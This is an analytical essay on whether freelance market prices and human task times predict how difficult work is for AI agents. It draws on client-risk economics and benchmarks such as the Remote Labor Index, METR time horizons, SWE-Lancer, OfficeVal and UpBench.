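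The feedback was also more like a round of revisions than a client explaining a vague request. All the jobs had already passed the test for complete instructions, and in the published algorithm the agent receives the rubric before its first attempt. The experts were mostly pointing out known requirements the agent had missed.

Human feedback costs money that the model's fees don't include. If a round of feedback on a failed job takes $10 of someone's time and gives GPT-5 a 19% chance of passing, it is worth paying for only when a successful result is worth more than about $53.

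## What client risk adds to the price

A client can pay more at the start for a freelancer who is less likely to fail, instead of paying for a second attempt. The $15 risk charge in the price of the checkout repair was this kind of payment. How much more a client will pay depends on client risk, which is the expected loss from late or failed work.

### What clients can't see

Yoganarasimhan (2013), in *The Value of Reputation in an Online Freelance Marketplace*, lists the risks a client takes in hiring a stranger online. The freelancer may do poor work, deliver it late or not at all, disappear with an advance payment, or steal the client's intellectual property. Quality is hard to specify in a contract, and winning damages from someone in another country is even harder.

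Clients can't be sure how able a freelancer is before hiring them. Ratings are less informative because most are excellent. Cui (2025), in *Bidding for Reputation*, studied 83,210 fixed-price programming jobs posted on Freelancer.com in 2018, and about 80% of the ratings in the data were five out of five. Once the work starts, clients can't easily see how much effort the freelancer is making. Some errors also surface only after the client has approved the work. For example, a repaired checkout page might pass every test but later reject foreign cards.

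### Who bears the risk

A freelancer on a fixed price earns nothing extra if the work is slow, and may not get paid if the job fails. An hourly contract shifts most of this risk to the client and gives the freelancer less reason to hurry.

A change at Freelancer.com suggests how much clients pay to guard against low effort. In August 2015, the platform introduced software that logs hourly freelancers' working time and takes regular screenshots. Liang, Hong and Gu (2016), in *Effects of IT-enabled Monitoring Systems in Online Labor Markets*, compared 8,563 hourly projects with 17,827 fixed-price projects from before and after the change. They measured the price premium, which is how far a bid exceeds the lowest bid for the same project. Relative to fixed-price projects, the premium clients paid on hourly projects fell by 30.1%, and the number of bids rose by 17.4%.

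Clients of hourly projects also gave less weight to a freelancer's record of completing jobs, which the researchers treat as a sign of effort. The clients gave quality ratings the same weight as before, perhaps because screenshots show that someone is working but not whether the work is good.

When the premium falls by 30.1%, the price falls by much less. For example, if the lowest bid is $10 an hour and the client pays $15, the premium is 50%. Cutting the premium by 30.1% brings it to about 35%, which lowers the rate by about 10%, to $13.50.

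Escrow, the deposit a client makes under a fixed-price contract, protects the fee only for a short time. Upwork releases the money automatically if the client does not respond within 14 days of submission, and clients on hourly contracts can dispute the previous week's hours. If the checkout page fails in the third week, the freelancer will probably have the money already, and even a full refund of $200 would not make up for $1,000 in lost sales. Yoganarasimhan notes that escrow and arbitration spread the risk between client, freelancer and platform, but give the client no information about how good the freelancer is.

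*When “Signals” Boomerang* examines a platform where freelancers could back their bids with a deposit of their own money, which went to charity if they forfeited it. Clients were less likely to hire freelancers who offered the deposit, and those freelancers performed worse. By contrast, the *Online Appendices for When “Signals” Boomerang* summarize a 2020 study by Barach and colleagues in which a platform's money-back guarantee strongly steered clients toward the sellers it covered. Clients may care most about getting their money back, though they may also have taken the platform's guarantee as a recommendation.

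### What clients pay for a reputation

Cui estimates that clients would pay 22 to 24 percentage points more for a freelancer with five good reviews than for a similar one with none. Cui measures bids relative to a job's minimum budget, so on the median job, with a minimum of $30, the difference is probably about $7. The median winning bid is $61. About half of the difference reflects what freelancers learn by doing the jobs. Only the other half, which reflects higher expected quality, can be a payment for lower risk.

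Clients don't always have to pay as much extra for a reputable freelancer as they would be willing to. Moreno and Terwiesch (2014), in *Doing Business with Strangers*, analyzed 1.8 million bids for 270,000 software projects posted between 2001 and 2010. Clients accepted higher bids from more reputable freelancers, but freelancers mainly used a better reputation to win more work and raised their bids only modestly. Some clients therefore got a more reliable freelancer for little extra money, while newcomers struggled to get hired.

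How much a client pays for reliability also depends on the client's experience. *Learning to Successfully Hire in Online Labor Markets* (Kokkodis and Ransbotham, 2022) studied 238,364 hiring decisions. Clients often began with cheaper freelancers who had weaker reputations. When those hires went badly, the clients moved to more reputable and more expensive freelancers, and stayed with that approach because it tended to work. Kokkodis and Ransbotham attribute part of the change to clients' confidence and attitude to risk. Two clients with the same brief can therefore pay different prices because one has had a bad hire.

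The available evidence does not clearly show that clients pay more for reputation when they have more to lose, though they should if they buy it to avoid losses. Yoganarasimhan found that clients valued reputation but gave it no more weight on jobs with larger maximum budgets. However, the jobs were worth at most $100, and a budget is a poor measure of what failure would cost, since a faulty $50 change to a payment system can do more damage than a bad $100 brochure. In a simulation of the same platform without its reputation system, revenue fell by 11.1%, with the largest losses on high-value jobs. Reputation may matter more when stakes are high, but the larger losses could also reflect the higher commission the platform earns on each of those jobs.

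### The break-even rule

Yi and colleagues use their formula for expected net value, E = sV − c, to work out when a more reliable method is worth its higher cost. Let sH and cH be the success rate and cost of the more expensive method, and sL and cL those of the cheaper one. The two methods are equally good when

sH × V − cH = sL × V − cL.

Solving for V gives the break-even value:

V* = (cH − cL) / (sH − sL).

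The client should choose the more expensive method if a successful result is worth more than V*, and the cheaper one if it is worth less. For example, suppose an AI system costs $2 and succeeds 40% of the time, while a freelancer costs $60 and succeeds 90% of the time. The freelancer costs $58 more and is 50 percentage points more likely to succeed, so V* is $58 / 0.5 = $116.

Yi and colleagues apply the rule to three methods. They suggest AI alone for low-value jobs, AI with human feedback for medium-value jobs, and a human alone for the most valuable jobs. They based the boundaries on a simulation and expect them to move as models improve and labor costs change.

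V* is $116 if the client pays the freelancer even for failed work. If the client instead notices every failure in time and gets a full refund, the client's expected payment is 90% of $60, or $54, and V* falls to $104. Escrow can therefore make hiring a person more attractive.

### When failure does damage

In the formula, a client whose job fails loses the fee and the hoped-for benefit, but nothing else. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits some adjustments for risk. One way to include such an adjustment is to let L be the additional damage from each failure, such as a fine for a wrong tax return. The expected net value becomes

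E = sV − c − (1 − s)L,

which is the same as s(V + L) − c − L. The last term is the same for every method, so the two methods now break even when V + L = $116, or

V* = $116 − L.

With a loss of $100 per failure, V* falls from $116 to $16. For a job worth $100 to the client, the expected net values are:

| Method | No additional damage | $100 of damage per failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI system ($2, succeeds 40% of the time) | $38 | −$22 |
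| Freelancer ($60, succeeds 90% of the time) | $30 | $20 |

The AI system succeeds 40% of the time in both cases, but the client should use it in the first and hire the freelancer in the second.

The $16 threshold applies to jobs that have to be done, such as a tax return. If the client can drop the job, the freelancer is worth hiring only when the result is worth more than about $78. Below that, the expected cost, including the 10% risk of $100 in damage, exceeds the expected benefit.

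High stakes can also raise the price. Setting the two expected net values equal shows that the most a client should pay for extra reliability is

(sH − sL) × (V + L).

Suppose one freelancer has a 90% chance of repairing a shop's checkout page, another has a 95% chance, and a working page is worth $1,000 to the shop owner. The owner should pay up to $50 more for the second freelancer. If a bad repair would also expose customers' card details and cost the shop $9,000, the owner should pay up to $500 more. The actual difference in price will be smaller if many reliable freelancers compete for the job.

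High stakes can make a job more expensive and discourage clients from giving it to AI, even if AI is just as likely to succeed at it. Someone who saw that clients rarely used AI for expensive jobs might conclude that AI was bad at them, when the clients were only avoiding the risk of a costly failure.

The case against using AI is weaker if the client can easily catch a failure before it does damage, because the client can then try the AI system for $2 and hire the freelancer only if it fails. High stakes should discourage the use of AI most when errors are discovered late, as they might be in a tax return or a structural calculation.

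### Do high stakes mean stricter standards?

One objection is that clients with more to lose are also harder to satisfy. A shop owner might accept a slightly awkward translation of a product description but not of a safety warning. The stricter standard would make the job harder for AI because the same work fails more often, as it did in Mertens and colleagues' study.

When missing one requirement can fail the whole job, as in Yi and colleagues' test, adding requirements can make the job much harder for AI. If an AI system meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, a careful client who doubles the requirements from ten to twenty would raise the AI difficulty (the share of jobs the system fails) from 40% to 64%.

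Higher stakes make work harder when they raise the standard the client will accept, but they don't always raise it. A column of figures has one correct total, whether the client needs it for a club newsletter or a loan application. An error in the loan application costs more, but the addition is no harder. Stakes are more likely to affect the standard in work that can be better or worse, such as translation, design and legal drafting.

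The grading method determines whether a benchmark reflects a client's stricter standard. For UpBench, experts wrote criteria that an evaluator could check objectively in a minute or two, and evaluators ignored any aspect of quality the criteria did not cover. A client's high standards therefore make a job harder in UpBench only if they appear in the written criteria. The Remote Labor Index requires the AI system to match the professional's work, so high stakes could create a real link between price and measured difficulty if they led the client to hire an unusually careful professional.

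Any link between client risk and difficulty for AI seems too weak to determine which kinds of work are hardest. In UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 56% of the engineering and architecture jobs on its first attempt but only 21% of the administrative support jobs, which were mostly data entry and transcription. Mistakes in engineering usually cost more than typing errors. However, Yi and colleagues chose simple jobs, so even the engineering jobs may have carried little risk.

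## What makes a task hard for AI

Claude Sonnet 4 did better in engineering than in data entry, which is some evidence against premise two, that tasks requiring more human skill and time are harder for AI. How much this result matters depends on why AI systems fail.

### How AI agents failed in 2025

When the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues went through roughly 400 evaluations to see what had gone wrong. They assigned each AI deliverable one or more kinds of problem:

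| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | An empty file, or one in an unusable format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Poor-quality work suggests that an agent lacks skill, but a corrupted or unfinished file may result from bad tools or a short time limit. Newer agents complete several times as many projects, so the mix of problems has probably changed.

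The few successes were mostly creative projects. Agents separated the vocals from the backing in a recording, made sound effects for a retro video game, and designed logos and advertisements. They also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. People would need very different training for these jobs. Their common feature is probably that an agent can do them by writing text or code, or by sending a description to an image or audio generator.

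### Medium and software

A language model works most directly with text. To make an animation or a floor plan, it has to write code that draws one, call a separate generator, or operate a graphical program by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. Each method can introduce different faults. Brand and Burnham point out that one of the original Remote Labor Index setups steered agents toward a particular video generator, so the agents' videos had that generator's faults, such as inaccurate lettering.

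The other setup was a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop or Fusion 360, a program for designing mechanical parts. Agents had to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable. The freelancers whose hours and prices appear in the index could use any software they liked, and some of them would presumably also have struggled without their preferred software.

For its 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety kept Linux but installed more than 30 programs and let agents use both the command line and the screen. One project was to make a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but its prongs were crude, and the Center judged that a client would not accept the ring. Better software access can make such a task somewhat easier, but the agent still has to notice what is wrong with the prongs.

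### Checking the result

AI developers can more easily train models on tasks whose results are easy to check. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, requires a way to score a large number of them. A computer can run a program's tests or compare an answer with the correct one, but it can't easily tell whether a brochure looks professional. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links recent gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

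Checks also help during the work, because an agent that can find its mistakes can fix them. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not verify their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development, where someone has to look at the result or try it out. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised the work. The Center says this improved results.

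However, a reviewing agent may have the same weaknesses as the agent it reviews. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it passed about as many of four earlier models' deliverables as human evaluators did. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and a malformed 3D model that did not match it. Anyone who opens the 3D model can see the problem, but a judge that can't reliably operate 3D software is likely to miss it.

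People can do the same check quickly. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to compare an AI deliverable with the professional's, and they agreed with each other 94% of the time.

### Training data and missing context

Language models learn largely from what people have published. The web contains a lot of text and code but few recordings of architects working on a floor plan in a design program. A skill that is scarce among freelancers may therefore be well covered in the training data. Paralegals were the best-paid freelancers in Braesemann and colleagues' study, yet much of the law they need to know is public text.

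Plenty of training text does not guarantee success. Mertens and colleagues found that, among job families, AI's success rate was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%. AI companies disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to test how much of such a difference comes from the data.

Missing context is a separate problem. An agent may know tax law well but not know which of a client's three spreadsheets is current. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval supply only the files an agent needs, while APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, hides the relevant documents among unrelated ones. Brand and Burnham compared the three in February 2026:

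| Test | Average human time per task | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% |

AI did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones. The messy files in APEX-Agents may be part of the reason, but APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, gave agents no web access and used a different grading method.

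None of these tests includes the policies and habits that an employee picks up over months at a company. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for employees.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without effort, while abstract reasoning is much more recent and people find it hard. This is now known as Moravec's paradox, and it implies that how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

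The paradox helps explain why AI agents submit work with obvious flaws. A freelancer notices at once when a voice-over sounds robotic or a house changes between two pictures. Almost everyone can notice such flaws, so the ability earns no extra pay, and some low-paid work should therefore be hard for AI.

Moravec's paradox does not explain why AI can do a perceptual task like separating vocals from a recording, or why METR found models worse than people at an abstract task, scoring philosophical arguments. Ease of checking and availability of training data explain these cases better. An engineer can mix separate recordings and train a model to recover the originals, which provides a large supply of examples with known answers. Nobody can produce correct scores for philosophical arguments that way. The paradox also does little to predict which of two desk jobs will be harder for AI, since evolution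 prepared people for neither.

### Errors over many steps

The usual argument for premise two is that longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. This argument is weaker if an agent can recover from errors. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it also catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it finishes the task 90% of the time. Length is therefore a much smaller obstacle in work that an agent can check as it goes.

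The hours a task takes a person are also a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent. Renaming 5,000 photographs by date could take a person days, but an agent can do it with one short script. Hours are a better guide when each step depends on the last and a computer has no shortcut, such as when a programmer tracks down a fault in unfamiliar code.

### Time horizons in software

Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR calculates time horizons from its 228 software tasks. METR had software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's figure instead. AI systems then attempted the same tasks several times each, and a program scored the results. For each system, METR fitted the curve

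log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where α again reflects the system's ability, t is the human time and β is how quickly the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The time horizon is the value of t at which p, the chance of success, is 50%. For GPT-4, it was about 4 minutes.

A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% success fails half of its two-hour tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. On the fitted curve, a tenfold increase in task length, from 25 minutes to about four hours, would lower GPT-5's success rate from 80% to 38%.

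*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

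Long time horizons are hard to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the tests contain few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guessed.

Even in software, a task's length leaves much of its difficulty for AI unexplained. When an AI system attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the system, the task's length and chance. Other features of a task must often determine whether a particular system can do it.

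Real work may also be harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% success, METR-style horizon estimates were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier. The time people need for software tasks can therefore be used to rank them by difficulty, but it doesn't show how long a task AI can handle in a real company.

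### Longer projects in the Remote Labor Index

In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 results for the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates were flat or rose slightly as tasks took professionals longer. Current models fail at some work that a skilled professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They finish other work in minutes, including some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

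Across 6,648 text-based tasks, Mertens and colleagues found a weak relationship between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it. The success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times as long, far less than the 42-point drop on GPT-5's curve. In roughly half of the job families, the relationship was not statistically significant.

In the Remote Labor Index, even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 of the 240 projects, and GPT-5.5 on 15, so chance could hide a modest decline in success as projects get longer. Random errors in the freelancers' self-reported hours would also make the relationship look flatter, but this effect should be small because the projects vary so much in length. By a rough calculation from the mean and median times, typical errors of a factor of two would flatten the slope by only about a quarter.

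Mixing different kinds of work could also hide a decline in AI success within each kind as tasks take people longer. But even among similar tasks, the relationship between human time and AI success is not always strong. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks.

### Different tasks for the same researchers

The tasks in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) all come from the company's own researchers, so hourly pay probably varies little between them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates that, from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without human intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

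EconoTimes does not give the length of either kind of task, and serving tasks may take longer than monitoring tasks. In OpenAI's October figures, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If each doubling in length reduced the log-odds of success by the same amount, serving tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as monitoring tasks to explain the whole gap in success rates. If monitoring tasks took 20 minutes, serving tasks would take 13 hours. In March, the success rates for the two lengths were 23% and 13%, a steeper drop in log-odds, so serving tasks would have to be only about 11 times as long.

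A gap that large is possible, but the kind of work probably explains part of it. Monitoring may mostly involve spotting familiar problems in logs, while serving code has to fit the company's private systems and run fast on its hardware.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that choosing better tasks to delegate may have contributed to the improvement since March. The standard is also strict. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in earlier OpenAI data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

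### Where premise two holds

For software tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests, the time a person needs predicts AI difficulty fairly well, except for tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. OpenAI's success rates by task length suggest that human time is also somewhat predictive for research tasks within one company. It is a weak predictor for text-based work across many occupations, and it does not seem to predict difficulty at all for the mixed freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. There is less evidence on human skill, but AI does better in engineering than in data entry, which suggests that the years a person needs to train do not reliably predict difficulty either.

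This weakens the case for using price in the Remote Labor Index, where price and hours are closely correlated. If hours are uncorrelated with AI difficulty, the formula for combining the two correlations allows a correlation between price and AI difficulty of anywhere from −0.62 to 0.62. Any such correlation would have to come from the part of the price that hours do not explain, such as a skill premium for work that is also hard for AI.

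## Tests of whether price predicts AI success

Hours are only one part of a price, so testing whether hours predict difficulty for AI can't show whether price does. A direct test compares AI results on tasks with different prices. Price is most likely to predict difficulty in software, where tasks are roughly of one kind and human time already predicts difficulty fairly well.

### Software tasks with real payouts

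*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test made from over 1,400 Upwork software tasks with total payouts of $1 million, ranging from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. In some tasks a model writes code that must pass automated tests, which experienced engineers verified three times. In others it acts as a manager choosing between proposals for a fix, and it succeeds if it picks the same one as the manager the client had hired.

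A payout for a software task can become a fairly direct measure of difficulty. Suppose a client offers $500 for fixing a bug, receives no usable fix, and raises the offer to $1,000 and then $2,000. The final price is high because nobody solved the task for less, though a dull task that few programmers noticed could end up at the same price. The SWE-Lancer announcement does not report whether any payouts rose this way or break down success by price.

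Expensive software tasks also tend to have more requirements, which makes them harder if missing one means failing the whole task. An AI system that meets each requirement 97% of the time, independently of the others, meets all of them 74% of the time when there are ten and 22% of the time when there are fifty.

The 22% figure depends on failures being independent, but an agent that misunderstands one feature may get a dozen requirements wrong at once. If failures always came together, the agent would meet all fifty requirements 97% of the time. Lenient grading also weakens the argument. Mazeika and colleagues told their evaluators to overlook minor flaws and missing non-critical parts in AI work if the professional's work had similar ones.

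SWE-Lancer's headline results do not show a clear effect of price. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, the best model in the original study solved about 26% of the coding tasks and 45% of the management tasks, and earned roughly $400,000 of the $1 million available. If price made no difference within either type of task, the model's share of the money would be between 26% and 45%, depending on how much of the money was in management tasks. If those tasks accounted for about three-quarters of the money, the expected share would be 40%, which matches the actual result. If they accounted for half, the expected share would be 35.5%, and the model would have done slightly better on expensive tasks than on cheap ones.

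### Office tasks with price labels

OmegaUse-OfficeVal, Zhou and colleagues' test of 100 office tasks, provides the clearest sign of a link between price and difficulty. A program scores each task from 0 to 100%. The score is zero if the finished file is unusable, and otherwise depends on how many of the requirements it meets and how much the agent damaged the rest of the file. The human baseline for each task is the best submission from the two or three people who attempted it.

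The tasks are worth $686 in total. If price had nothing to do with success, each model's share of that money should be close to its average score. These are the average scores, with the shares of the money calculated from the paper's price-weighted totals:

| | Average score | Share of total price |
|---|---|---|
| Best human submissions | 27.8% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 15.5% |
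| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 11.2% |

Every model did worse on the more expensive tasks, and so did the people, as we would expect if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. But the correlation between a task's price and a model's score is weak, between about −0.1 and −0.2 by a rough calculation from the published distributions. The five models also attempted the same 100 tasks, so a few expensive tasks that happen to be hard would lower all five scores.

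The way Zhou and colleagues priced the tasks could produce some of this link. Three experts estimated most of the prices by considering each task's complexity, the occupation and typical pay. An expert who thought a task looked complex would therefore have given it a higher price, regardless of what a client would have paid. The other prices came from office workers who knew what similar tasks had cost to outsource online.

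The researchers discarded outlying estimates. If the three experts estimated $4, $5 and $9, for example, they would drop the $9 and use $4.50, the average of the other two. This limits the effect of one unusual estimate, but it doesn't help if all three experts overestimate how much more clients pay for complex work. Using only the real price signals would avoid this problem, but it would leave about 20 tasks to compare.

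The tasks also pay very little, an average of $6.86 for 2.3 hours of work, or about $3 an hour. A weak link between price and AI success among tasks this cheap may not hold for projects that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### What AI agents earned in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of prices, up to $22,500. In the 2025 results, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the total value. The averages below come from dividing each agent's earnings by the number of projects it completed:

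| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Average per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | $172 |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | $173 |
| GPT-5 (graphical desktop) | 2 | $858 | $429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | $105 |

Every agent's average is well below the mean project price of $633. This gap alone does not show that AI agents could do only the cheap projects.

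Most projects cost less than the mean, because a few very expensive ones pull it up. The median is only $200. Mazeika and colleagues describe the prices as roughly log-normal, meaning the logarithms of the prices roughly follow a bell curve. In a log-normal distribution with this median and mean, 78% of projects would cost less than the mean.

By a rough calculation, an agent that completed six projects at random, regardless of price, would therefore average less than $633 about 70% of the time. Its average would typically be a little over $400, and would be as low as Manus's $287 about 30% of the time. So Manus's earnings are quite compatible with price making no difference.

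The other agents' low averages add less evidence than they seem to, because the agents attempted the same projects and probably succeeded at many of the same ones, such as simple advertisements and charts.

The results are also compatible with a strong effect of price. Manus succeeded on only six projects, so the typical price of the projects it can complete could be about three times higher or lower than the sample suggests. The number of successes is also uncertain. Two of the researchers rechecked 50 randomly chosen evaluations and found no successful work that evaluators had wrongly failed, but the rate of such errors could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice Manus's success rate.

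Newer models complete enough projects for a better test. Fable 5 had the best score in the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 results, at 15.8%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported an earlier score of 16.1%, from a run that US export controls had interrupted after 218 of the 240 projects. The later score implies that Fable 5 completed about three of the remaining 22.

With 38 successes, the typical price of the projects Fable 5 can complete would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 instead of three. The Center's update covers how long projects took professionals, but not the projects' prices or how much the new models earned.

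Even Fable 5's total earnings would be a poor test, because the $22,500 project accounts for about 16% of the index's value. An agent that completed only that project would earn about 16% of the money, which matches the share of projects Fable 5 completed. A better test would compare the logarithms of the prices, so that one very expensive project could not decide the result.

### Success rates by kind of work

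Many readers want to know whether AI fails more often on better-paid kinds of work. Yi and colleagues report success rates by category for UpBench but do not publish average prices for the categories. Pay from Braesemann and colleagues' study of 2013 to 2020 gives a rough substitute:

| Category | Jobs | Claude Sonnet 4, first attempt | GPT-5, first attempt | Hourly pay for similar work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
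| Web, mobile and software development | 19 | 68% | 53% | $16–17 |
| Data science and analytics | 14 | 64% | 50% | $16–17 |
| Writing | 43 | 51% | 14% | $15–16 |
| Translation | 12 | 17% | 8% | $15–16 |
| Administrative support | 33 | 21% | 6% | $6–9 |

Success rates were close to the reverse of what we would expect if better-paid work were harder for AI. In that case, software would have the lowest rate and administrative support the highest. Rates also differed within a pay group. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 51% of writing jobs but only 17% of translation jobs, although both belong to the same group.

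Some of these differences could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's 17% in translation is two jobs out of 12, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The gap between software and administrative support is less likely to be due to chance, because their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (about 43% to 87% for software and 9% to 39% for administrative support).

A more serious problem is that the agents had no web access. Their few tools let them read text attachments and save files. These limits probably affected some categories much more than others. Most of the administrative jobs were data entry and transcription, and the largest group of sales and marketing jobs was lead generation and telemarketing. An agent without a browser can't look up a company's phone number, and one that can only read text can't transcribe a recording. UpBench's check for complete instructions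 should have removed some of these jobs, but perhaps not all.

The agents in this test completed a fifth or fewer of the jobs in the lowest-paid category, so low pay didn't guarantee success. But a current agent with a browser and a speech recognition program might do much better at administrative work. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that low-paid work is inherently hard for AI.

The pay figures are also hourly rates rather than prices for whole jobs. Yi and colleagues' records include the payment for each job, so they could compare prices directly. However, UpBench's jobs are simple and may leave out the more expensive jobs in every category.

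### Comparisons between benchmarks

The Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents cover work at very different levels of pay. Brand and Burnham list the best scores on all three as of February 2026:

| Test | Kind of work | Average pay per hour | Average price or value per task | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly multimedia | $22 | $633 | 4% |
| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | About $57 | $398 | 74% |
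| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Not published, but high | Not published | 30% |

Dividing the average price or value by the average hours gives $22 an hour for Remote Labor Index projects and $57 for GDPval tasks. AI scored 4% on the projects and 74% on the tasks, so it did far worse on the work with the lower hourly rate. But the average Remote Labor Index project costs more than the average GDPval task, so by average price per task, AI did worse on the more expensive work, as we would expect if price predicted difficulty. The order could change again if medians replaced the averages, because the median Remote Labor Index project costs only $200. Because the result depends on the measure of price, this comparison is very weak evidence on whether price predicts AI success.

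GDPval also estimates dollar values instead of using prices. It multiplies the estimated hours for each task by the occupation's median wage. Experts created 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP.

Suppose a task's value is its length multiplied by the median wage in its occupation. If that wage is $30 an hour, a four-hour task is valued at $120 and an eight-hour task at $240, even if the shorter one needs a rare skill or carries a high risk. Within an occupation, value depends only on length, so testing whether AI fails more often on more valuable tasks would only test whether it fails more often on longer ones. A comparison between occupations would also test the effect of wages, but not the effect of what clients pay for individual tasks.

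Outsiders can't easily run even these tests. Zhou and colleagues point out that GDPval's public release does not include the time or value of each task.

The tests score work differently. In GDPval, experts choose between the AI's work and a professional's. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% includes ties, and it won outright 60% of the time. The Remote Labor Index also compares AI work with a professional's, but APEX-Agents has an AI judge check the work against a list of facts. A model could therefore score higher on one test than on another without being better at the work.

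AI scores on these tests have also changed faster than pay. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows a top score on APEX-Agents of 75.5% (±4.7 points), by Sonnet 5.5, and a score of 73.5% for Opus 5.5. The leaderboard links to a revised version of the tasks, so the improvement since February's 30% may not be entirely due to better models. But the revision could explain most of the increase only if it made the tasks much easier. The GDPval score of 74% is from February, and current models would probably do better.

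In February, the best score on APEX-Agents was 26 points higher than the best score on the Remote Labor Index. With Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, the gap is now about 60 points, though Fable 5 is older than Sonnet 5.5. Bankers' and lawyers' pay has surely not changed enough relative to animators' pay to explain the wider gap. AI has recently made more progress on some highly paid office work than on multimedia work that pays $22 an hour.

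### What could hide or create a link

Errors in the reported prices are probably a minor problem for the Remote Labor Index. As with the reported hours, the true values vary so much that even random errors of a factor of two would flatten the price trend by only about a fifth. When a freelancer gave a range, Mazeika and colleagues used the midpoint. They did not adjust for inflation, but this matters little because most of the projects with known dates were less than five years old and prices range from a few dollars to thousands. Prices are missing for 5% of the projects.

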